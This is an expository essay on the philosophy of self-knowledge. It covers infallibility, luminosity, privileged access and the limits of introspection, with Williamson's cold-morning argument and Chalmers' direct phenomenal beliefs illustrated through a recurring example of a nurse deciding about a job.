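# How far minds can be known: error about oneself, error about others, and AI models of what people believe

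## What it means to know a mind, one's own or another's

In philosophy, self-knowledge is knowledge of one's own mental states, such as sensations, thoughts and beliefs. Most philosophers since Descartes have held that it differs markedly from all other knowledge, including knowledge of other people's thoughts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), they agree much less about what the difference is, and a minority of philosophers deny that there is one.

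An everyday case illustrates most of what is in dispute. Nora, a nurse, is offered a job at a hospital in another city and sincerely tells her friend Ben that she wants to take it. Ben has watched her leave the contract unsigned for two weeks, and he concludes that she wants to stay where she is. Then the hospital withdraws the offer. Nora is surprised at how relieved she feels, and over the following months she realizes that she had wanted to leave nursing altogether and that neither hospital had ever appealed to her. She and Ben were both wrong about what she wanted, though Ben had noticed something she had missed.

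An author can decide what Nora wanted in a made-up story, but judging a real person's mental state requires a *criterion*, a measure for scoring the judgement as right or wrong. Nora's relief and her later choices seem like a decent criterion, but a friend could still argue that she only came to want a different career after the offer fell through.

Ben worked from Nora's behaviour. Nora presumably used *introspection*, which is how people learn of their own current or very recent mental states without watching their own behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) notes that someone who discovers she is angry by seeing her face in a mirror has learned something about her own mind, but few philosophers would say she had introspected. Sackur's *Introspection* (2026) also distinguishes introspection from perception of the outside world and from the senses that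 track the state of one's own body.

### Which states are at issue

Nora was wrong about a desire. It would be much harder to believe that she was wrong about whether she had a toothache. Alston's *Varieties of Privileged Access* (1971) distinguishes phenomenal states from dispositional ones. Phenomenal states are the present contents of consciousness, such as sensations, images, feelings and passing thoughts. Dispositional states are beliefs, desires and attitudes, which a person can have while thinking of something else, or while asleep. A standing belief shows in what a person would say and do across a great many situations, and no single act of introspection can cover them all, so there is plenty of room for error. A toothache seems to be wholly present at once, and philosophers who think people can't be mistaken about their own minds are usually thinking of sensations like it.

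Knowledge of one's own passing thoughts is a little less secure than it looks, because they are gone so quickly that a report of what one was thinking a minute ago relies on memory. In a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* quotes, William James wrote in 1890 that even writers who insisted that people apprehend a conscious state with perfect accuracy had to admit that memory of it could fail a moment later.

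Motives are harder to know than feelings. Alston gives the example of an overprotective mother who keeps her daughter away from social life so that the girl won't become a rival. The mother sincerely denies this and says that she only wants to keep her daughter from harm. She may be right about everything she feels and still be wrong about why she acts as she does. No major philosopher now holds that people have infallible knowledge of what causes their own judgements, decisions and behaviour, and perhaps none ever did, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on introspection.

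People also judge how much they know. When a student leaves an exam convinced that she knew the material, she is making a judgement about her own mind, but one that someone else can check by grading the exam. No one can check a report of a headache this way. Attitudes are nearly as hard to check, since philosophers generally accept no workable measure as overriding what a person says about her own attitudes. Error about oneself is therefore easiest to demonstrate where people never had much claim to be immune from it, and hardest to demonstrate for sensations, where that claim is strongest.

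### Infallible, self-intimating, incorrigible, privileged

Alston collected passages from philosophers, from Descartes, Locke and Hume to writers of the 1960s, who held that people are especially well placed to know their own minds. He showed that they were making several different claims. Four concepts in this debate need exact definitions.

*Infallibility* is the thesis that one cannot have a false belief that one is in a certain mental state, so if Nora believes that she is in pain, she is. *Self-intimation*, which Alston calls "omniscience", is the converse thesis that being in a mental state is enough for knowing that one is in it, so if Nora is in pain, she knows it. *Luminosity* is weaker. A condition is luminous if being in it puts a person in a position to know that she is in it, even if she does not actually come to know it. *Incorrigibility* is the thesis that nobody else could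 have grounds that show one's report of one's own mental state to be mistaken. *Privileged access* is a way of knowing one's own mental states that others lack, and philosophers have often held that it is more secure than the ways open to others.

Alston relates infallibility and self-intimation to a standard analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. Under infallibility, having a belief guarantees that it is true and justified. Under self-intimation, if something is true, the person is guaranteed to believe it with justification. He also describes a more modest position, self-warrant, under which having a belief guarantees only that it is justified. The belief can still be false, but the person is never at fault for holding it.

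These definitions are easy to confuse. Suppose Nora has ten headaches in a month. She is busy on the ward and notices only six, but she never believes she has a headache when she has none. All her beliefs about having a headache are true, yet she misses four headaches, so this is what infallibility without self-intimation would look like. (Anyone who doubts that a headache can go unnoticed may substitute fits of jealousy.) Now suppose she notices all ten, but twice, after a bad night, mistakes tiredness for a headache. This is self-intimation without infallibility, because she notices every headache but two of her beliefs are false.

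Suppose next that no scan or test could ever overturn what she said on those two occasions. Her reports are then incorrigible, even though two of them are wrong. A. J. Ayer had this combination in mind when he wrote, in a lecture that Alston quotes, that a person reporting his present thoughts and feelings "may not be infallible, but still his word is sovereign". Infallible reports must also be incorrigible, because nobody can expose a mistake that cannot occur, so Alston ranks incorrigibility as the weaker claim.

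If the hospital has a scanner good enough to expose the two false alarms, Nora still knows about every headache she has, but her word is no longer final. This is self-intimation without incorrigibility. If the hospital removes the scanner and she again misses four headaches, her reports are incorrigible because nobody can overturn them, but self-intimation fails because she doesn't know about some of her headaches.

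A person can have privileged access to her own mind and still be wrong about it. The philosopher Crispin Wright considered, and rejected, a comparison between such access and taking one's turn with a kaleidoscope. Only the person at the eyepiece can see the pattern, so anyone who wants to know which colour dominates should ask her. But she might be colour-blind without knowing it, or report eightfold symmetry when anyone who knows how the toy is built could tell her that the symmetry is sixfold. Philosophers who think of introspection as a kind of detection still find the comparison apt.

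The stronger theses do not by themselves amount to a privilege either. If a telepath detected every one of Nora's headaches and, like Nora, could never be wrong about them, Nora would be infallible and her headaches would be self-intimating, but she would have no advantage over the telepath. This is why Alston adds to each of his formulations that no one else stands in the same relation to the person's states. Incorrigibility could even come from custom. On a view sometimes attributed to Wittgenstein, people treat one another as authorities on their own states because the rules of their shared language require it. Such a rule could give each person the last word whether or not anyone had a special way of looking inward.

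Infallibility, self-intimation and incorrigibility are claims about what is *possible*, so one good counterexample would refute them, but a record without exceptions would not prove them. Defenders of infallibility now limit the thesis to beliefs that come from introspection. If Ben had talked Nora into believing that she wanted to stay when she didn't, she would have had a false belief about her own desires, but defenders don't claim that such errors are impossible, because her belief would have come from Ben rather than from introspection.

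The other caution is that older texts often use "incorrigible" to mean "infallible". David Armstrong and Sydney Shoemaker both did so in 1963. Ayer did so in 1936, but by 1963 he was using the word for what others cannot correct. Alston noticed Thomas Nagel using it for self-intimation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008) uses it for a belief that its holder is incapable of giving up, such as that of a mother who cannot stop believing her son innocent of a murder even while doubt torments her. An attack on "incorrigibility" from the 1960s is quite likely to be an attack on infallibility.

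### Knowing what one could have been wrong about

Nora could have been wrong about nearly everything she believes, but it would be odd to conclude that she knows nearly nothing. *Fallibilism*, a term from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, is the view that no belief ever has conclusive support. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism* distinguishes this view from the claim that all beliefs are false, since the two are sometimes confused in popular writing about science. Most epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) are fallibilists, and most of them also think that people know a great deal, so they hold that one can know what one could have been wrong about. Someone might also accept a restricted fallibilism that covers the senses but exempts mathematical reasoning, or beliefs about her own pains.

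Many people doubt that a belief can be knowledge if it might be false. The encyclopedia's answer uses the example of the student waiting for her exam result. She studied, she concentrated, and her marks on similar exams have been good. While she waits, the most she can say is that if she passed, then she knows it. Since she is still wondering whether she passed, she naturally doesn't claim to know. An examiner who has seen the mark can ask whether she knew, given that she did pass and had good reason to believe it. A fallibilist says yes. People may resist the idea of fallible knowledge because they answer the examiner's question from the student's position. That diagnosis is plausible, but it does not settle how good her reasons had to be, and epistemologists have not agreed on an exact account after some sixty years of trying.

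Knowledge also differs from certainty, which comes in more than one kind. Psychological certainty is complete conviction, and a person can have it without good grounds. Moon's *Certainty* gives the example of Fred, who is certain that all vaccines are dangerous. Epistemic certainty is the best standing a belief can have, and a person may have it without feeling especially confident. When Nora says she is certain she wants the job, she reports her conviction, but the belief may not warrant it.

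Lotteries are a problem for the view that knowledge is just true belief with a high enough probability. *Knowledge, assertion and lotteries* (1996) considers a lottery with 20 million tickets and one winner. The chance that a given ticket loses is 0.99999995, yet its holder seems not to *know* that it is a loser, or to be in a position to say flatly that it is. If she then reads the winning number in a newspaper, most people would say that she now knows, although newspapers surely misprint things more often than once in 20 million times. *Lotteries, knowledge, and inconsistent belief* defends the view that she knew all along, while granting that most epistemologists disagree.

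In practice, it is often more useful to ask how far to trust somebody's confidence. *Calibration* is the match between how confident a judge is and how often the judge is right. Suppose Ben guesses on 100 occasions what Nora thinks about something, and says each time how sure he is. On 50 occasions he says 90 per cent but gets only 35 right, or 70 per cent, so he is overconfident in those guesses. On the other 50 he says 60 per cent and gets 30 right, so he is well calibrated in those. Across all 100 guesses, his confidence averages 75 per cent and his accuracy is 65 per cent.

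Now take another friend who says "65 per cent" every single time and is also right 65 times out of 100. Her calibration is perfect. It is also useless for deciding which of her guesses to believe, whereas Ben's confidence, inflated as it is, does at least point towards his better ones. And good calibration is compatible with a lot of error, since someone who says 90 per cent and is right nine times in ten is wrong the tenth time. (The philosopher Alvin Goldman uses "calibration" for a different job, that of finding out under which conditions, and about which subjects, introspection is reliable.)

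### Beliefs about beliefs

*Belief attribution* is judging that someone, oneself or another, believes something. Ben correctly judged that Nora believed she wanted the job, but he was wrong about what she actually wanted. An attribution can be accurate even when the belief itself is false, so whether Ben knew Nora's mind depends on which of her mental states he was trying to judge.

A *higher-order belief* is a belief about a belief, such as Ben's belief about what Nora believed. If Nora suspects that Ben thinks she is fooling herself, her suspicion is one level higher. People also have higher-order beliefs about themselves, as when Nora believes that the ward is short of staff and also believes that she believes it. Doubt about attributions like Ben's is thin doubt, which is about what another person thinks or feels, rather than thick doubt, which is about whether there is a mind there at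 all.

Most writers now use *theory of mind* to mean the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states, and to predict behaviour from them, however that capacity works. Some psychologists take the word "theory" literally. In the 1990s Alison Gopnik argued, using evidence from children, that people apply a theory to themselves just as they do to others. An experimenter tricks a child into a false belief and then reveals the truth. Children become able to say what they had wrongly believed at about the same age as they become able to attribute false beliefs to others. If they could observe their own beliefs directly, we would expect them to manage this earlier for themselves than for others. Gopnik attributed adults' sense of direct access to an illusion of expertise, like that of a chess player who seems to just see how strong a move is. The evidence remains contentious, and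 Gopnik allowed that people have some direct access to evidence about their own minds.

Researchers also test this capacity in *language models*, which are computer programs trained on large bodies of text to predict how a text continues. These models now underlie AI systems that answer questions and carry out tasks. A *principal* is a person or organisation whose instructions an AI system acts on, and an *evaluator* is a person or process that tests or grades the system's behaviour.

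## Whether any belief about one's own mind is immune to error

Infallibility is the claim that, necessarily, if a person believes she is in a mental state, then she is in it. Without any restriction, the claim is false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kate believes her therapist when he mistakenly tells her that she resents her mother. Defenders of infallibility exclude beliefs like Kate's from the claim because they come from someone else and not from introspection.

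Limiting the thesis to introspection still leaves counterexamples. People are notoriously poor judges of their own jealousy, and bickering couples in films and novels often sincerely deny being in love when everyone around them can see that they are. These errors don't depend on being misled by someone else, such as a therapist.

*The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (Schwitzgebel, 2007) argues that people make gross errors about their current conscious experience, even in favourable conditions and after extended reflection. One of its topics is peripheral vision. Most people suppose that they see a broad, stable scene that is hazy only at its borders. When they direct their attention away from the centre of the scene, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they find that surprisingly little of it is clear. Both judgements come from introspection, and they conflict, so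 at least one must be false.

That leaves sensations such as a toothache. In 1973 Frank Jackson defended an infallibility thesis that covered only current phenomenal states. Descartes held something similar, with a condition attached. He thought that people can perceive their sensations clearly if they take care to judge no more than their inner awareness strictly contains, and he added that this was "a very difficult rule to observe". Someone who feels a pain and judges that she has hurt her foot has already broken it. (Even a sensation about which nobody could form a false belief might go unrecognized, as Timothy Williamson has argued of feeling cold.)

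Almost all philosophers and psychologists now reject the general claim that introspection is infallible. They still disagree about whether some narrow class of introspective beliefs is immune to error.

### Thoughts that make themselves true

Descartes imagined a demon powerful enough to falsify everything he believed about the outside world. Even then, he wrote, "I certainly seem to see, to hear, and to be warmed". In his most famous argument, the *cogito* (Latin for "I think"), he infers that he exists from the mere fact that he is thinking. As long as he attends carefully to his own thoughts, even a demon who controls them cannot make his evidence of thinking misleading, because to deceive him the demon would have to make him think something false, and he would then be thinking.

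The *cogito* makes Descartes certain of one belief at one moment. It does not show that his beliefs about his mind are true in general, and a person could accept the argument while doubting every report she has ever given of her moods.

In 1988 Tyler Burge drew attention to a larger group of thoughts that are similarly protected from error. One example is "I am now thinking that writing requires concentration". Thinking this includes thinking that writing requires concentration, so the thought makes itself true. The same holds for nearly any thought a person reports this way, even one she doesn't believe. Someone who knows that the moon is not a cheese is still right when she thinks "I am now thinking that the moon is a cheese".

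The cheese example also shows how little Burge's thoughts cover. "Thinking that" means only having the thought in mind. If Nora had said to herself "I am now thinking that I want the job", she would have been right even though she didn't want the job. The guarantee doesn't extend to "believe" or "hope", since running a sentence through one's head doesn't make one believe it or hope for it. Nor does it extend to the past tense, because "I was just thinking that..." relies on memory. Some thoughts about one's own thinking even make themselves false, such as "I am not thinking about my mother".

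A puzzle that Paul Boghossian set out in 1989 suggests why so few beliefs about attitudes are like Burge's. On standard accounts, an attitude's relations to other things partly determine which attitude it is. Wanting coffee, for example, is partly a disposition to go to the kitchen if one believes there is coffee there. Some philosophers include relations to one's surroundings, and hold that nobody could want water in a world that had never contained any H2O. Boghossian asked how anyone could have privileged access to such a state, and found only three possible bases for it: inner observation, inference, or nothing.

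Each of them has a difficulty. Observation seems to reveal what a state is like in itself but not how it relates to anything else, just as looking at a man doesn't reveal that he is an uncle. Inference seems to give Nora no privileged knowledge of what she wants, because other people can infer it too. Knowledge that rests on nothing is rare. The thoughts Burge describes may be examples, but most of what people know about themselves is not self-verifying.

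Philosophers have challenged every part of this trilemma. Burge and John Heil deny that recognizing a state requires identifying the relations that make it what it is, and a child does seem able to recognize her uncle without working out how they are related. Fred Dretske and Alex Byrne accept that self-knowledge may rest on inference but deny that it therefore loses its privileged status. In Gareth Evans's well-known example, someone who wants to know whether she believes there will be a third world war considers whether there will be one and answers accordingly. She can't find out what Ben believes that way, which suggests how self-knowledge could be inferred and still be privileged. David Pitt holds that people do observe their attitudes introspectively, and he takes this to weaken the case for treating attitudes as relational.

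These replies may well save privileged access, but they don't support infallibility. A child who recognizes her uncle by his coat will sometimes run up to a stranger in a similar coat, and an inference can go wrong in the step from premise to conclusion. Outside Burge's special cases, the ways of knowing an attitude that Boghossian's critics defend leave room for error.

### Mistaking cold for pain

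Much of this does not apply to sensations, since a pain does not obviously depend on its relations to anything else. The usual argument against infallible beliefs about sensations therefore relies on counterexamples.

In 1988, Paul Churchland described a captured spy whose interrogators briefly press a hot iron against his back 19 times, then secretly use an ice cube the 20th time. Churchland suggests that the spy will at first react much the same way, and that for a moment he will mistakenly think he is in pain. Sydney Shoemaker gave a gentler version in which someone tells a blindfolded person that a razor is about to cut his neck, then places an ice cube there. In both cases the belief is a sincere, introspective one about a present sensation.

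A defender of infallibility can reply that the expectation caused a real pain, so the spy's belief was true. What a person feels depends on his nervous system as well as on what touches his skin, so dread alone might be enough to hurt him. Nothing in the story rules this out, because the spy would flinch and cry out either way. But infallibility requires that expectation can *never* produce the belief without also producing the pain. This is much less plausible than the already plausible claim that dread sometimes hurts, and the defender has no evidence for it beyond the thesis she is defending.

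Churchland also gives cases that don't depend on expectation. He argues that mistakes about very brief sensations are inevitable. He also imagines a woman who lost all feeling of touch and pain through nerve damage when she was young and regains it 50 years later. It would be strange if she could instantly sort her new sensations without error.

A dental patient may be the hardest case for someone who defends immunity to error. David Rosenthal describes a patient who feels the drill in an anaesthetized tooth, takes the sensation for a dull pain, and later realizes that it is only pressure. Giustina and Kriegel (2017), in *Fact-Introspection, Thing-Introspection, and Inner Awareness*, observe that the feeling need not change when the patient changes his mind. If it doesn't, he has judged the same sensation in two incompatible ways. The defender could insist that the pain must have turned into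 pressure when he reconsidered, but her only reason for saying so would be to protect her thesis.

A different defence, which A. J. Ayer held in the 1940s, is that people can be mistaken about their present experience only in a verbal sense. On this view the patient who says "pain" has a correct belief but uses the wrong word, like someone who says "Tuesday" when she means Thursday. J. L. Austin objected, in lectures published in 1962 as *Sense and Sensibilia*, that someone can wrongly call a colour "magenta" for several reasons. She may have slipped, or may not know which shade the word names. But she may also have failed to attend to the colour properly, and then her mistake is about the colour. The dental patient seems to have made this last kind of mistake. He knows what "pain" and "pressure" mean, and while he thought he was in pain he might well have raised his hand to ask for another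 injection, which a slip of the tongue wouldn't usually lead someone to do.

### When the sensation is part of the belief

David Armstrong offered a general reason to expect these mistakes that doesn't depend on the ice cube examples. He took a sensation and a belief about it to be "distinct existences", two separate things in the mind. Following Hume, he held that there are no necessary connections between distinct existences, so the belief could occur without the sensation and would then be false.

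The argument is valid, and philosophers who still defend some infallible beliefs mostly dispute its first premise. If a sensation could be part of the belief about it, that belief could not occur without the sensation, just as a ham sandwich can't exist without ham, and Hume's principle would not apply.

This reply belongs to the *acquaintance* view of self-knowledge, which philosophers usually associate with Bertrand Russell. On that view, a person is sometimes aware of her own state directly, with no intervening process, rather than through something else, as when she learns from a wet pavement that it rained overnight. Terry Horgan and Uriah Kriegel argued in 2007 that having an experience already involves being aware of it, so forming a belief about it may take little more than a shift of attention.

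Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, explains how a belief could contain an experience. His example is Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and then sees something red. She attends to the new quality in her experience and forms two concepts from that one act of attention. The first, E, points to the quality, as the word "this" would. She forms the second, R, by making the quality itself part of the concept, so what R stands for depends on which quality is there. If her experience had been greenish, R would have been a concept of that greenish quality. When she judges that E is R, the judgement can't be false, because the quality she is attending to determines what both concepts refer to.

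Chalmers calls this a "direct phenomenal belief", and he grants that it is immune to error more or less by definition. The substantial claim is that people really form such beliefs. One might object that an experience can change too fast for a belief about it to stay accurate. He answers that the concept has something like a slot for the quality, so its content changes when the quality does. He treats the person who expects a burn the same way. If she forms a direct concept of what she feels, it will be a concept of cold, and she will be right about that. She goes wrong when she classes the feeling with the hot sensations she remembers.

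The protection covers very few beliefs. It doesn't cover "I am in pain" or "I am having a red experience", because in each a person applies a concept she already had to a new case. Chalmers thinks these beliefs are almost certainly fallible, and they are the ones people usually mean when they say that nobody can be wrong about her own sensations.

Whether a belief is guaranteed to be true depends on how the person formed it, not on its content. Suppose Mary forms the concept R by attending to the left half of her visual field and then applies it to the right half. If both halves are the same shade, her belief is true, and it arguably has the same content as the guaranteed belief she would have formed by attending to the right half. But she could have been wrong, because the two halves could have been different shades.

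John Pollock considered and rejected a view of this kind in 1986, partly because it can't guarantee the truth of negative beliefs, such as "I am not in pain", since an experience that isn't occurring can't be part of a belief. He was right, but this is an objection only to the claim that all beliefs about one's own mind are infallible. He also pointed out that having an experience isn't enough for having a belief about it, because the person must also think about it. He concluded that the view makes infallibility trivial.

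Horgan and Kriegel reach a similarly small class by adding restrictions until they have a thesis whose denial, they think, defies credulity. *The Limited Phenomenal Infallibility thesis* (Stratman 2022) sets out the result. The belief must be about a single current experience. The person must think of the experience by how it feels, not through a description such as "the sort of experience that tomatoes cause". The belief must also be *bracketed*, meaning that it leaves out everything about how the experience relates to other things, including its usual causes and how the person would classify it on another day. Such a belief is written B[e, p], where e picks out the experience and p the way it feels. The thesis is that, necessarily, if a person has such a belief at a time t and still has it at a roughly simultaneous time t*, then it is true at t*.

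With bracketing, the person with ice on his neck is right that it feels like *this*, even if he is wrong that he is in pain. Horgan and Kriegel apply the same reasoning to Roderick Chisholm's speckled hen. On their view, someone who sees a hen with 49 speckles and believes there are 48 can still believe truly that what she sees has "this feature", however many speckles that involves.

Stratman suspects that Horgan and Kriegel would answer any further case by bracketing again. He objects instead that the beliefs in question don't exist. They would have to be *occurrent* beliefs, passing events in consciousness, whereas a genuine belief must be able to outlast the experience of making up one's mind. If he is right, "all beliefs of this kind are true" is either false or true only because there are no beliefs of this kind.

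Chalmers had considered a related worry, that a concept so short-lived is not a concept at all, and he replied that a person could surely form a concept moments before she died. This doesn't quite answer Stratman, because the dying person's concept would have lasted if she had lived, while Mary's concept R can't outlast the experience that gives it its content. But a belief may not need to last. Someone who judges that a light has just flickered, and forgets it at once, seems to have believed something for a moment. Part of this disagreement may be about how to use the word "belief".

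### Whether being right requires being able to be wrong

A line of criticism that goes back to Wittgenstein holds that if any beliefs about one's own mind were immune to error, they would not be achievements. He imagined someone trying, alone, to set up a language for her own sensations, and argued that she could not distinguish using a word correctly from seeming to herself to use it correctly. Armstrong summarized the general idea: "If you can't be wrong, then you can't be right either." Crispin Wright connects it with concepts. To apply a concept is to sort things into those that fall under it and those that don't, and he holds that a person is really doing that only if some kind of error is possible.

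This is persuasive about concepts but less so about individual uses of them. Nora can't be wrong when she thinks "I am now thinking that the ward is short of staff", but she could misapply the same concept of thinking to a colleague who has fallen asleep with his eyes open. Chalmers makes the equivalent point about Mary, who can't misapply the concept R to the experience from which she formed it, but might falsely believe that her sister is having an R experience now.

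But part of the criticism still holds. "It feels like this" is nearly empty. Nora can't tell Ben anything with it, and it won't help her decide whether to take an aspirin. For that she has to judge that she has a headache, which means comparing what she feels now with what she has felt before, and she can get that comparison wrong.

Giustina and Kriegel distinguish introspecting *that* one is hungry, which requires the concept of hunger, from simply introspecting one's hunger, which does not. They imagine someone who drinks from a can of Orangina that contains chocolate milk. For a moment she is too surprised to apply any taste concept, yet she is certainly aware of the taste. They contend that the errors in the standard cases come from applying concepts rather than from the underlying awareness, and they challenge critics of introspection to find a counterexample.

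They also suggest that the awareness itself may be infallible. This depends on a theory of consciousness that they openly adopt without defending, according to which an experience is reddish *because* it represents itself as reddish. On their account, to introspect is to shift attention within the experience. Someone absorbed in a sunset might devote, say, 80 per cent of her attention to the sunset and 20 per cent to her seeing of it, then reverse those proportions when she introspects. The awareness she has increased is what makes the experience what it is, so there is no independent fact for it to misrepresent.

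Even on these generous assumptions, the result is not an infallible belief, since Giustina and Kriegel themselves say that attending to an experience without concepts never produces a belief on its own. Infallible *knowledge* of one's sensations would still require a judgement, and a person who classes a sensation with others can make the dental patient's mistake.

### Beliefs that can't be false and reasons to be certain

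Someone can hold a belief that can't be false and still not be entitled to complete certainty about it. Because 53 is necessarily prime, nobody can falsely believe that it is prime, but a student who merely guessed it shouldn't be certain. The LessWrong Wiki's *Absolute certainty* likewise notes that a person's uncertainty about mathematics doesn't make the mathematics uncertain.

Chalmers gives an example of this gap in introspection. Nancy attends to a patch of colour in her visual field and tries to pick out its exact shade, but she hasn't noticed that the left side is a slightly different red from the right. Her "this shade" therefore picks out nothing, since there is no reason for it to mean one red rather than the other. The belief she then forms seems to be a direct phenomenal belief but isn't one. All direct phenomenal beliefs are still true, but Nancy is wrong about whether hers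 is one, and she has no reason to suspect this until she notices the two shades.

Beliefs in the protected class cannot be false, but she should not be certain of hers if she is unsure that it belongs to the class. Suppose she is 99 per cent sure that it does, and thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of being true if it doesn't. Her confidence in the belief should then be 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.8, which is 0.998.

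Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, has argued that nobody should be completely certain of anything. The mathematical part of his argument, in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, starts by converting a probability P into odds, P/(1 − P), so a probability of 0.9 becomes odds of 9 to 1. It then uses logarithms to express the odds in decibels, so that one can add the strength of each piece of evidence instead of multiplying. A claim with a probability of 0.0001 is at about −40 decibels. Evidence that is 100 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false adds 20 decibels, which raises the claim to about −20, a probability of about 0.01.

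On the ordinary scale, 0.9999 and 0.99999 look almost equal and very close to 1, but in decibels they are 40 and 50, and 1 is infinitely far away. No finite amount of evidence can therefore raise a lower probability to 1. For this reason, Yudkowsky proposes that 0 and 1 should not count as probabilities, just as infinity doesn't count as an integer. He admits that probability theorists would have to rederive some theorems, because they normally assume that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1.

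The arithmetic is right, but it shows only that certainty would require infinitely strong evidence. The strength of evidence for a claim is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the evidence couldn't occur unless the claim were true, the second probability is zero and the ratio is infinite. The *cogito* seems to be such a case, because the claim is that some thinking is going on, the evidence is a thought, and a thought can't occur without thinking. So infinitely strong evidence is sometimes available, and Yudkowsky needs a further reason to deny that anyone can rely on it.

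He gives one in a companion essay, *Infinite Certainty*. He argues that being 99.99 per cent confident that 53 is prime implies that one could make 10,000 equally secure statements and be wrong only about once. He doubts that anyone could do it, because people make slips even in easy arithmetic. The weakness is in "equally secure". There would be no errors among 10,000 true instances of Burge's pattern. But a person making up her mind can only go by which statements strike her as impossible to get wrong, and 10,000 of those would probably include a few mistakes like Nancy's.

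So the argument is strong against certainty about most introspective beliefs, including some that can't in fact be false. A probability of 1 is also very hard to revise. If Nancy gives her belief a probability of 1, the standard rules of probability keep it at 1 after any evidence she had given a nonzero probability, so she can't learn from a second look that there were two shades of red. The LessWrong Wiki adds an objection based on the logarithmic scoring rule, which grades a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what turned out to be true. Going from 0.998 to 1 would improve Nancy's score by only about 0.002 if she is right, but would make her penalty infinite if she is wrong.

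The argument is weakest against the *cogito*. Yudkowsky's general worry is that one's reasoning may have gone wrong, but faulty reasoning is still thinking. The worry also doesn't make Burge's thoughts any less true. Someone who misunderstood why "I am now thinking that writing requires concentration" verifies itself might wrongly doubt it, but she would still be right every time she thought it.

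The beliefs that remain are few and short-lived. They include the belief that one is thinking, and thoughts of Burge's form for as long as they last. They also include judgements that a present experience feels like *this*, if Chalmers, Horgan and Kriegel are right that such judgements are beliefs. None of them is about what a person wants, why she acts, or even whether she is in pain. If Nora had told Ben only what she could not have been wrong about, she could have said that she was thinking about wanting the job, but he would still have needed evidence such as the unsigned contract to judge whether she wanted it.

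## Whether one can always tell what state one is in

Someone could never form a false belief about her own mind and still be in pain or in love without being able to find out. If these states are luminous, however, she can find out just by considering the matter.

Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) contains the best-known argument against luminosity. In his usage, someone who is in a position to know something and has done what she can to decide the question does know it. He concludes that the only luminous conditions, if there are any, are curiosities such as the condition that one exists.

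### A cold morning

Williamson's main example is feeling cold. Suppose that Nora wakes at dawn feeling freezing and gradually warms up until she feels hot at noon. She spends the whole morning concentrating on whether she feels cold, so whenever she is in a position to know that she does, she knows it. She warms so slowly that she can't notice any change from one millisecond to the next. A six-hour morning contains 21.6 million of these steps, yet she can easily tell noon from dawn. Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, describes a long row of rods in which nobody can tell any rod from its neighbour by length, but anyone can tell the first from the last.

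The argument has four premises:

1. If Nora feels cold at a given moment, she knows at that moment that she feels cold. (This is luminosity, applied to a morning on which she is paying full attention.)
2. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later.
3. She feels cold at dawn.
4. She does not feel cold at noon.

These premises can't all be true. Nora feels cold at dawn, so by the first premise she knows it, and by the second she still feels cold a millisecond later. Applying both premises 21.6 million times leads to the conclusion that she feels cold at noon, which contradicts the fourth premise.

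The third and fourth premises only describe the morning, so the one to reject must be the first or the second. Williamson keeps the second and rejects the first, luminosity. So at some moment Nora feels cold but is not in a position to know it.

(It may seem doubtful that anyone can make up her mind in a millisecond. Berker, in *Luminosity Regained*, suggests keeping the number of steps and making each one longer. At one second a step, Nora would take 250 days to warm up.)

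Williamson thinks he can repeat the argument for almost any condition that can fade gradually. An agonizing pain can subside completely, two words that a person uses as synonyms can slowly come to differ in meaning, and a belief can slowly stop being rational. Berker notes that if the argument works for rationality, someone could hold an irrational belief and be unable, even on reflection, to discover that it was irrational.

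### Why a true belief can fall short of knowledge

The second premise, a *margin-for-error principle*, implies that Nora can know she feels cold only if she is not on the edge of not feeling cold. Williamson bases it on the idea that knowledge has to be *safe*, meaning that someone who knows a thing could not easily have been wrong about it. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, illustrates safety with a person who looks out of the window and correctly believes that it is raining. But she is looking at an image of rain that a prankster is projecting onto a screen outside the window. If the real rain had just stopped, she would still have believed it was raining, so she doesn't know that it is.

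An example with invented numbers shows how this applies to Nora. How cold she feels is scored from 0 to 100, and she feels cold at 50 or above. Her score falls steadily from 90 at dawn to 10 at noon. Her impression of how cold she feels can be off by up to 3 points in either direction, and she believes that she feels cold whenever her impression is 50 or more.

At a true level of 80, her impression is between 77 and 83, so she can't be wrong about feeling cold. At 51, it could be anything from 48 to 54. If it is 52, she correctly believes that she feels cold. But she could also have had an impression of 52 at a true level of 49, and the same belief would have been false. Since 49 and 51 are too close for her to tell apart reliably, she could easily have been wrong, and her true belief isn't knowledge. If every level within 3 points counts as close, her belief is safe only from 53 upwards.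 She feels cold for the first three hours of the morning, but she is not in a position to know it during the last thirteen and a half minutes, while she falls from 53 to 50.

### How much the argument takes away

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Keith DeRose replied in 2002 that the argument affects only marginal cases. Someone who feels very cold would not be wrong about feeling cold in any nearly identical situation, so she can know that she feels cold. This is correct, and Williamson can accept it. In a sentence from his book quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare material, he grants that much is in fact accessible to our knowledge, but holds that "almost nothing is inherently accessible to it".

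DeRose's point doesn't save luminosity as Williamson defines it, because the definition makes no exception for marginal cases. Limiting the thesis to people who feel *very* cold doesn't help either, because that condition also has a boundary, perhaps at 80, and the argument works just as well there. Reed (2006), in *Shelter for the cognitively homeless*, instead proposes a weaker conception of luminosity that he thinks escapes the argument and still gives Cartesians enough of what they wanted.

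The argument does not show that people are often wrong about what they feel. Nora's beliefs between 53 and 50 may all be true, even though, by this argument, they are not knowledge. She can make mistakes only between 53 and 47, a range she takes 27 minutes to cross. If her impression is equally likely to be off by any amount up to 3 points, she will be wrong for an average of just under seven minutes in six hours. Real people may be wrong much more often, but only evidence about them could show that.

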